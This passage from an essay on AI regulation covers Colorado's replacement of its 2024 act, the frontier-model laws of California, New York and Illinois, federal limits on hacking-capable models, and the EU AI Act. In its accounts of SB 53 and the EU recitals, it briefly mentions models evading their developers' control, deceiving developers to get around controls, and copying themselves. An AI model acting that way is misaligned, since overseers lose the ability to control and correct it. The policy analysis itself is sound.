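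President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws then named Colorado's act as burdensome, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. In its complaint, xAI argued that the state was forcing developers to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law*, 2026). It also argued that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague.

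Two weeks later, the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. It argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups, while exempting systems meant to increase diversity. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said the act made companies infect their products with "woke DEI ideology". Weiser agreed to pause enforcement, and the court approved (HR Dive, 2026).

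The legislature then repealed the act and replaced it with SB 26-189, which Polis signed on May 14, 2026. The new law adopts many recommendations from a task force that Polis convened and that met for six months, according to Colorado House Democrats (2026). It applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

### What Colorado dropped and what it kept

The table compares the 2024 act with the final text of the new one, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

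| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk management program and impact assessment | Deployers | Dropped |
| Yearly check for discrimination | Deployers | Dropped |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Notice that a system plays a part in a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public posting is enough |
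| Explanation after a refusal | Required | Required within 30 days, in plain language |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Required | Required |
| Review by a person | If technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Information from developers to deployers | Required, including material for impact assessments | Required: intended uses, data types, known limits |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

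This matters for diffuse harm like that of the earlier screening program, which passes 30 of every 100 applicants from one group and only 27 from an equally qualified one. Under the 2024 act, the employer would have had to look for this kind of discrimination every year and report any it found. Under the 2026 act, each rejected applicant can find out that a program influenced the decision, correct mistakes in their data and ask a person to reconsider, but nobody has to compare the two groups' pass rates.

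Colorado's choice matches the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, in which far more people ranked human control first than ranked fairness first. The right to human review is stronger than the phrase "commercially reasonable" suggests. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the system, must look at the underlying evidence, and may not simply accept the system's output.

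Other parts of the 2026 act are weaker. The act largely exempts hospitals, doctors and health plans, except when they make decisions about jobs. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) objects that it exempts many of the industries likely to use automated decisions. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the department would need two-fifths of one full-time employee.

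The new act is broader than other rules in a few ways. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that California's regulations cover only tools that substantially replace human decision-making, while Colorado's act covers any tool that materially influences a decision. Alston & Bird notes that small deployers have lost the exemption they had in 2024. State laws against discrimination still apply to automated decisions, and people can still sue under them.

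The two sides still disagreed over the details in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, he complained that the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" was not binding, and that the state had published no estimate of the cost to businesses. EPIC (2026) and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

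### Who told a story?

Supporters of both acts argued mostly in general terms. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Rodriguez’s Bill to Establish Standards for Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cited biased decisions in hiring, housing, finance and health coverage but gave no example. Two years later, a sponsor spoke of what was owed to "someone" who is denied housing or a job or loses health care. Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists 23 witnesses at the Senate hearing in May 2026, 21 of whom represented organizations. It records each witness's position but not their words, so some may have described particular cases.

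Colorado had a possible counterpart to Robert Williams. "D.K." is a Deaf Pawnee woman who had worked five tax seasons for the software company Intuit and received bonuses every year. When she applied for a promotion in 2024, Intuit had her record answers in an automated video interview made by HireVue. She asked for human captioning and did not get it, according to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025). Intuit turned her down, and she received feedback to "practice active listening". In an account for the ACLU of Maine, she called the comment "deeply offensive".

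Her account is as concrete and affecting as Williams's, but it could not have prompted the 2024 act. Intuit invited her to the interview five weeks after Polis signed the act, and the ACLU filed the complaint the following March. The public also knows her only by her initials.

Even with a sympathetic victim, the discrimination is hard to see. The ACLU argues that the software was likely to score D.K. lower, citing research in which speech recognition got every other word wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, but it does not cite a score the software gave her. Williams, by contrast, could hold the blurry photo next to his face. The ACLU relied on existing laws against discrimination, and this gave some support to opponents who said those laws were enough. D.K.'s case did not save the 2024 act, and the ACLU of Colorado, which helped bring the complaint, testified for the replacement.

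When Polis signed the 2026 act, Senate President James Coleman, a sponsor, said he had once applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing, then applied again two weeks later as James and got it, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). That kind of discrimination is easy to picture, but he did not say that software was involved.

The most concrete accounts at the 2024 Senate hearing came from the bill's critics, who described what it would do to their own companies. Jon Nordmark, who runs Iterate.AI, said his company would probably lay off software developers to pay lawyers. Michael Boucher, another founder, said Taylor Swift would be just as upset if someone had made fake pornographic images of her with ordinary editing software, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). Legislators therefore heard from specific people who expected to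 bear the bill's costs, but heard about the people it would protect only as a group.

### The same bill in three other states

Connecticut's version had the support of IBM and Microsoft and passed the state Senate in April 2024. The House never voted on it because Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, said he would veto it, as Richards recounts for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. After another failed attempt, Connecticut enacted a different law in 2026. According to Engine, it sets rules on frontier developers, chatbots and the safety of young people, and creates a program that lets companies test AI under relaxed rules. The state thus dropped its general bill on a diffuse harm and legislated on two subjects known for vivid accounts. By then, though, California and New York had passed laws on both subjects that it could copy.

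In 2025, Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI. The following year the state enacted a much milder law that requires a study of whether independent bodies could check AI systems against good practice.

New York's Senate, by contrast, passed a broad bill against algorithmic discrimination in 2026 and sent it to the Assembly in June. The bill, S 1169, would require independent audits of high-risk systems. It has no famous victim behind it either, so the broad approach can still win votes without one, at least in one chamber.

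Lamont's veto threat in Connecticut and the veto in Virginia both came before Trump's executive order. Governors of both parties worried about overregulation, and one governor's worry was enough to stop a broad bill. Polis, who signed Colorado's act, also backed a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws.

### Did the law fail because nobody could picture the harm?

A single decision rarely shows that software discriminates. Detecting a gap between pass rates of 30 and 27 percent, with an 80 percent chance of success, requires results from about 3,500 applicants in each group. No rejected applicant has such records, so nobody affected could defend the 2024 act from their own experience.

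The diffuseness of the harm also gave opponents practical arguments. Kouri Marshall of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, spoke of his own experience of discrimination as a Black American, then told senators that it is not always possible to determine what or who caused an AI system's biased results. The Colorado Technology Association said that people who cannot tell whether discrimination caused a refusal might appeal every refusal they dislike. The 2025 deal collapsed over the related question of which company should pay. Diffuseness therefore weakened the act both by leaving the cause without a public face and by making blame hard to assign.

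In its 2026 session, Colorado's legislature both removed the duty of care and passed a law on conversational AI, HB 26-1263. Juliana Peralta, one of the teenagers whose deaths California's legislative staff described, lived in Colorado. The picturing explanation predicts this pattern. But the chatbot law covered a narrower range of companies, and Trump's order had exempted child safety, so comparing the two decisions does not isolate the effect of the stories.

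The history of the 2024 act counts against the explanation. Legislators passed the act quickly and without a victim to point to, so a harm that is hard to picture can still be regulated. The act ran into difficulty afterward, when businesses had to prepare to comply.

The act's breadth made it costly for many kinds of business. It covered about seven areas of life, so its critics at the House hearing included insurers, bankers, hospitals, technology companies and general business groups. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, cites an estimated first-year cost of about $20,000 per company for a similar California law on larger businesses. That is a small sum for a bank but not for a startup. When legislators reduced the act's duties in 2026, opposition nearly vanished. The state's technology and hospital associations, which had both wanted changes in 2024, testified for the new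 bill, and no witness opposed it.

Colorado's narrower 2021 ban on unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms, which passed on party lines, is still in force, and the 2026 act explicitly relies on it. The ban addresses the same diffuse harm and uses the same contested word, "discrimination", but it regulates only one industry.

"Discrimination" also became a more partisan word. All nine sponsors of the 2024 bill were Democrats, but only six Republicans voted against it in the Senate's final vote, according to *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (The Sum & Substance, 2024). By April 2026 the Justice Department was calling the idea of algorithmic discrimination an ideology. The 2026 act removes every reference to algorithmic discrimination (CFO Dive, 2026), and its sponsors include the Senate's Republican leader, Cleave Simpson. Idaho's legislators had likewise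 dropped a requirement on bias in 2019.

Federal pressure probably affected how far Colorado retreated more than whether it retreated. The promise to revise the act dates from June 2024, before Trump's return to office, but it did not cover the duty of care. The legislature later removed that duty, which xAI and the Justice Department had attacked in court. The governor's task force had started work months before the lawsuit, so the suit may have sped up a decision that was already likely. EPIC notes that the repeal may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

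### Insurance denials and prices

The broad laws didn't fall away simply because the harms were diffuse, since states still regulated other automated decisions. Babwah Brennen counts at least six laws enacted in 2026 that restrict health insurers' use of AI, in Republican-led states such as Iowa and Democratic-led ones such as Washington. Colorado dropped its general duty of care but passed a health insurance law of its own, HB 1139. Engine reports that the law bars health insurers from denying coverage solely on the basis of AI-generated data about groups, and requires a qualified person to make the final decision when AI recommends a denial.

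Patients denied coverage are more likely than rejected job applicants to have stories to tell. They know which treatment the insurer refused, they receive a decision they can dispute, and their doctor may say in writing that the insurer is wrong. If a patient dies while waiting, the family has a case as vivid as any chatbot lawsuit. But neither Babwah Brennen nor Engine mentions a patient in describing these laws, so there is no good evidence yet that patients' stories produced them. Doctors and their associations also have a direct interest in keeping the final decision with a qualified person, and that may have been enough to get the laws passed.

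The laws on pricing are a better test because the harm is diffuse and involves no deaths. Dynamic pricing uses software to change a price from moment to moment or from customer to customer. A shopper who pays 40 cents extra seldom knows it. Democratic-led Connecticut and Republican-led Nebraska both limited AI-enabled dynamic pricing in 2026. The same week Colorado replaced its broad act, its legislature also passed a bill against using AI to set individualized wages.

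These laws suggest that people can win protection from a diffuse harm without a named victim when the rule covers one practice and does not depend on proving bias against a group. Pricing laws may also have had an advantage because nearly everyone can imagine paying too much, even without hearing a story about it, while many people never expect to suffer discrimination. Records of the hearings in Iowa and Washington would show whether patients testified, and so whether stories helped the insurance laws pass or only their narrow scope did.

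## Did warnings of catastrophe produce the laws on frontier models?

Supporters of Colorado's act rarely named anyone it would have protected. People who warn that AI could end humanity cannot name victims, because the disaster hasn't happened. Yet California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models that were written with catastrophes in mind. The warnings probably brought the subject to legislators' attention, but expert advisers, companies and security officials strongly influenced what governments then required.

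### Two open letters, a summit and an order

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If companies did not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Besides raising the risk of extinction, they asked whether machines should be allowed to flood the news with propaganda and take over all the jobs.

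The one-sentence statement on extinction followed on May 30. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, organized it, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. No government imposed a moratorium, but President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, and Britain opened the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on November 1. There, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

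Biden's order required companies to report their safety tests to the government for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold no known model had reached. The order also addressed diffuse harms by telling federal agencies to issue guidance against discrimination by software that screens tenants, helps federal contractors hire or decides who gets public benefits. Biden's White House had been working on discrimination since its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and the order continued that work five months after the extinction statement. This suggests only that alarm about extinction did not displace the older concern about present harms.

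President Trump revoked the whole order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The provisions on discrimination and those on catastrophe ended together, when the presidency changed parties.

A film may have had a small part in Biden's executive order on AI. The Associated Press reported in October 2023 that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, a deputy chief of staff who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

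This anecdote is poor evidence that the film led to the order. The film opened in July 2023, the same month the administration announced that it was preparing an order and two months after the White House had called in the heads of leading AI companies. So the film probably wasn't the source of the idea, and it doesn't explain the rules on tenant screening. At most, it strengthened the feelings of a president who was going to sign an order anyway.

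### A bill for models that did not exist

Catastrophe scenarios are easiest to trace in California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. One of its three outside sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its staff analysis with a letter in which current and former OpenAI employees warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". The staff also quoted the pause letter and the extinction statement.

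They acknowledged that the bill covered models not yet known to exist, since the most advanced ones had used about a tenth of the computing power that would bring a developer under its rules. To justify acting early, they quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which argued that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harms. On this argument, a legislature doesn't need a focusing event, and a vivid forecast has to prompt the law as Love Canal prompted Superfund. Wiener was more restrained in his statement to the committee, where he spoke of hard lessons from the unchecked growth of earlier technologies and did not mention extinction.

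The bill's duties closely matched the scenarios. Before training a large model, a developer would have needed a way to shut down every copy it controlled. The bill would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill judged models by size and cost, when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He compared it unfavorably with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. He used present harms to argue against a law on future ones,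 the reverse of what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

Newsom's stated reasons may not fully explain his veto. The technology industry had lobbied intensely over the bill (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*), and Newsom noted near the start of his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

### What survived the veto

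Newsom then asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, for a policy framework. One of the group's leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047, while Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, reviewed a draft. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, but took no side on any bill. Wiener changed a new bill, SB 53, to match the report more closely, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*.

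The table compares SB 53 with the June 2024 version of SB 1047. Legislators later amended SB 1047 again, but the vetoed version still included liability and shutdown rules (*Los Angeles Times*, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The details of SB 53 come from the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
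|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Mass casualties from weapons; mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure or a model's own crimes; comparable harms | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident involving weapons, autonomous crime or escape from control |
| Who has duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing cost | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue |
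| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Liability | Damages for victims, deletion of the model, and penalties of up to 10 percent of its development cost, then 30 percent | Penalties of up to $1 million |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No such duty |
| Safety plan | Written, with a copy to the state | Published online |
| Outside audit | Required from 2028 | Not required |
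| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Both bills cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that commit crimes on their own, so these scenarios remained in the legislation after the veto. SB 53 lists a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, as in accounts of AI takeover. However, SB 53 requires the deaths or damage to arise from a single incident, so it covers the decisive catastrophe that Kasirzadeh describes but not the accumulative one, and it would not cover a gradual loss of human control over the economy.

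The duties shrank much more than the definitions did. For a model that cost $100 million to develop, excluding labor, the June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company it counts as large.

Incident reporting rules changed in a similar way. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if the theft had demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt yet. SB 53 requires them to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception to SB 53's requirement of actual harm is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which can be reportable before anyone is hurt.

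Legislators made some of these cuts in response to opposition, as the committee's staff noted. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. The bill then passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

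The two bills are a useful comparison because the author, the governor and the feared harms were the same. The version that cost companies much less became law, which suggests that compliance costs mattered more to the outcome than the strength of the warnings. The comparison isn't perfect, because by 2025 Newsom had the expert report he had asked for. *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, a news report on the experts' work, also noted their finding that AI capabilities had "rapidly improved" since the veto. That should have made the warnings more convincing in 2025, yet the law was weaker than the bill Newsom had vetoed.

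### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. Penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. In her memo she complained of broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

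Her first proposal was a complete rewrite, which City & State New York (2025) linked to the wishes of wealthy AI developers. Legislative leaders won some concessions, but the final version, signed in March 2026, closely follows California's. Penalties are now at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It also added an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

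Party politics may have helped the act become law. Hochul signed it shortly after Trump's order against state AI laws, and wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". But regulating frontier models is less closely tied to Democrats than regulating algorithmic discrimination became. Sarah Lightner, a Republican state representative in Michigan, introduced a similar frontier model bill.

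Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The House passed the law, SB 315, by 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that no other state requires such audits and that much of the rest of the law follows California and New York. The auditors check whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, so a developer with weak commitments could pass. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected that nobody yet offers credible audits of this kind, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026).

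The unanimous vote in Illinois is probably better evidence that having earlier laws to copy helps a bill pass than that legislators were alarmed about extinction. Legislators could by then point to two such laws, and large developers supported the bill.

### When models could hack

The warnings of 2023 were about models that nobody had built. By the spring of 2026, cyberattacks, one of the dangers on California's list, had become much less hypothetical. Anthropic released its Mythos model, which had advanced hacking ability, only to a handful of partners so that they could secure their software.

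The federal government first responded with a voluntary program. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump rejected one draft order on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a milder order on June 2. Under that order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before other partners get the model. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

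Ten days later the government issued an export control order, and Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its most advanced models, for all users. After two weeks officials let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5. OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, the South China Morning Post reported in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI complied but did not want such limits to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

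None of the three state laws could have kept a model from the public this way. The officials behind these limits feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would misuse the models, an ordinary national security concern that doesn't depend on machines taking over. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as giving systems human values, to security, such as protecting them from attack. Evidence of what a model could do, together with existing export powers, led to these limits within days, after three years of extinction warnings had not.

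Officials' account of the rules is hard to check. In July a White House official denied that the government approves releases, but CNBC's sources said it was deciding who got access (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in all but name.

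Real incidents also made the warnings more believable. The Hugging Face incident had already horrified focus groups, and in September CBS News called a hacking incident disclosed by Anthropic the fourth of its kind. Members of Congress proposed powers much like those California had given up. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a BillTrack50 summary. By September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

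The incidents may have helped these proposals, but Obernolte and Trahan had already circulated a draft AI bill at the beginning of June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes Washington as already searching for a federal approach that week.

### What the warnings asked for

Compared with the warnings, the state laws are modest. Signers of the pause letter wanted companies to stop training. Signers of the extinction statement compared AI to nuclear war, and even a civilian nuclear plant needs a license to operate. Under SB 53 a large developer needs no license and may release any model if it publishes a safety framework, follows it and reports on the model's risks. It can also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

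Extinction risk also did not dominate legislators' agendas. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, followed 1,102 AI-related bills in the 2025 sessions and found only a dozen on AI safety, about 1 percent, in nine states. It counted 33 broad consumer protection bills like Colorado's and 320 on deepfakes. If legislators simply followed dread, there should have been many more safety bills. Deepfakes had identified victims and a remedy that few people opposed.

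The laws reach further than the number of states suggests, though, because only a few companies build frontier models, and they tend to sell the same ones everywhere. Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Three laws on frontier models may therefore affect more users than 14 laws on companion chatbots.

How much the laws change companies' behavior is a separate question. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 codifies what large companies already claim to do. But a company that breaks its published promises now risks a penalty as well as bad publicity. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That criticism is fair, because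 the law doesn't require audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument was stronger in 2025 than after June 2026, when the government concluded that some models were too dangerous to release freely.

### Which companies wanted these laws?

Critics such as Kayser-Bril, Hanna and Bender suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe to avoid other rules. If so, we would expect the companies to welcome laws on catastrophe, at least weak ones, and resist laws on present harms. Their record on the state bills partly supports this suspicion.

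| Bill | In favor | Against or critical |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Elon Musk, who owned xAI; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta; California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress |
| SB 53 (signed 2025) | Anthropic | Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Chamber of Progress; three other trade groups unless amended |
| SB 315 (signed 2026) | OpenAI, Anthropic | Trade groups, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association |

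OpenAI's chief executive and the head of Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement, yet a year later their companies opposed the first serious American bill to act on its warning. OpenAI argued that Congress should deal with such risks. Companies continued to push back quietly against the much weaker SB 53, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. In New York, Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a campaign against him. This opposition makes it unlikely that the companies wanted laws on catastrophe as a shield.

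The laws are also a poor way to hold back smaller rivals, since most of their duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue.

Musk's record fits the critics' theory best. He signed the pause letter and supported SB 1047, and in 2026 his company xAI sued to block Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. But one businessman's record doesn't show that the industry has a strategy, and xAI presented its suit as a defense of free speech.

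The theory fits 2026 better than 2024. OpenAI backed the Illinois bill, which required far less than SB 1047, except on audits. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a frontier developer's June blueprint for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the three state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. A company proposing this would be accepting light rules on catastrophe partly to prevent stricter ones.

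However, the rules it would escape are mostly about the same danger. The FRONTIER Act would block new state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, but would leave consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states. Chatbot laws like California's could therefore remain. A law on biased hiring software could also survive if courts treated it as consumer protection. Colorado's repealed act, for example, was titled "Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence".

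## What did each kind of account change in the EU AI Act?

American lawmakers dealt with chatbots, biased decisions and frontier models in separate bills, with different sponsors and governors. The European Union covers biased decisions, frontier models and sexual deepfakes in one law, the AI Act, so the same institutions weighed all three kinds of harm. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts each law. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament, whose members are called MEPs, each adopt a position on the draft and then negotiate a common text. Each stage leaves a document that shows when an idea entered the law.

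### Four tiers before ChatGPT

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) summarizes the Act as sorting AI systems into four levels of risk: prohibited, high, limited and minimal. Most of the duties fall on companies that develop high-risk systems.

The method comes from European product safety law, which requires manufacturers to show that a product meets certain standards before they sell it. The Commission extended this method to fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. The high-risk tier therefore has two parts. One covers AI inside products that safety law already regulates, such as toys and medical devices. The other lists stand-alone uses, including hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing and border control. The developer of a biased hiring program would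 have to look for the bias and correct it.

The first draft of the Act thus covered bureaucratic harm but not the most capable general models. If lawmakers noticed only vivid dangers, we would expect the opposite.

### The Dutch benefits scandal

Europe already had a notorious case of bureaucratic harm. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, stopped their childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over minor mistakes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from these families, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). From 2013 the office also used a self-learning algorithm to flag suspicious claims. It treated a low income or a second nationality as a sign of risk, and Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an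 urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) concluded that ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

These parents received a bill, so they knew they had been harmed, and journalists could tell the story through individuals. A Politico article, *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022), opens with Chermaine Leysner, a student with three small children who received a demand for more than €100,000. Her letter came in 2012, a year before the algorithm went into use, so it can't have caused the demand. The article acknowledges that nobody knows why the office singled her out. Her story is a fair account of what the benefits system did to families, but it shows little about what AI did.

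The scandal's clearest link to the Act is the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which an organization works out whose rights a system might harm before using it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) criticized the Dutch authorities for never carrying one out. On April 5, 2022, the Dutch parliament called on its government to require one before using algorithms to make decisions about people. *Netherlands sets precedent for human rights safeguards in use of AI*, by the civil-society law center ECNL, then urged EU countries to write the requirement into the AI Act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP on Parliament's negotiating team, was already pushing for it, and argued that the Commission's draft would not prevent a repeat of the scandal. On June 30, 2022, Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs leading Parliament's work on the bill, told colleagues that the assessment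 was "missing in the Commission's proposal", as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* reported.

The final Act includes the assessment in Article 27. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

The timing fits, the rule addresses a gap that the scandal exposed, and at least one negotiator cited the scandal as a reason. But several political groups wanted the assessment, and Agence Europe's report of the June debate doesn't mention the Netherlands. The scandal probably strengthened the demand for the assessment and gave supporters an example that was hard to rebut, without being the only reason for it.

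The scandal also changed less than its critics hoped. Van Sparrentak wanted to ban fraud prediction based on profiling, but the Act generally permits software that decides on benefits, under the conditions for high-risk systems. The Commission treated the scandal mainly as a Dutch matter. In June 2022 MEPs asked what it had done about "this clear breach of the fundamental rights of EU citizens" (European Parliament, *The Dutch childcare benefit scandal, institutional racism and algorithms*, 2022). That October the Commission replied that it understood the racial profiling had stopped and that it would keep monitoring the case (European Parliament debate record, 2022).

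### What ChatGPT added

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission's first draft had no rules for such models and that the Council and Parliament added the rules later. Scholars usually attribute this change to ChatGPT. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) says its release caught European policymakers off guard, and *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) attributes both institutions' proposals to a "ChatGPT frenzy".

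This explanation works better for Parliament than for the Council. The Council adopted its position in December 2022, according to the timeline in *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), days after ChatGPT came out. Twenty-seven governments can't have negotiated a new category of AI in that time, so the idea must predate ChatGPT. Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, after months of excitement about ChatGPT and a few weeks after scientists and company heads signed the statement on extinction. Its version added rules for "foundation models", large models that companies adapt to many uses.

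ChatGPT was a product that millions of people could try, not an account of harm, and it made lawmakers think about a technology that their draft did not fit. The influence of catastrophe warnings is easier to see in the category that came out of the negotiations, general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that, under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. Developers of these models must evaluate and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

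One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, mentions chemical and nuclear weapons, hacking, loss of human control and models that copy themselves. These dangers appeared in the warnings of 2023, and the 2021 draft covered none of them in this way. The recital also mentions harmful bias and discrimination. The scenarios therefore seem to have shaped which dangers the category covers, but lawmakers also included diffuse harms.

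### What France, Germany and Italy resisted

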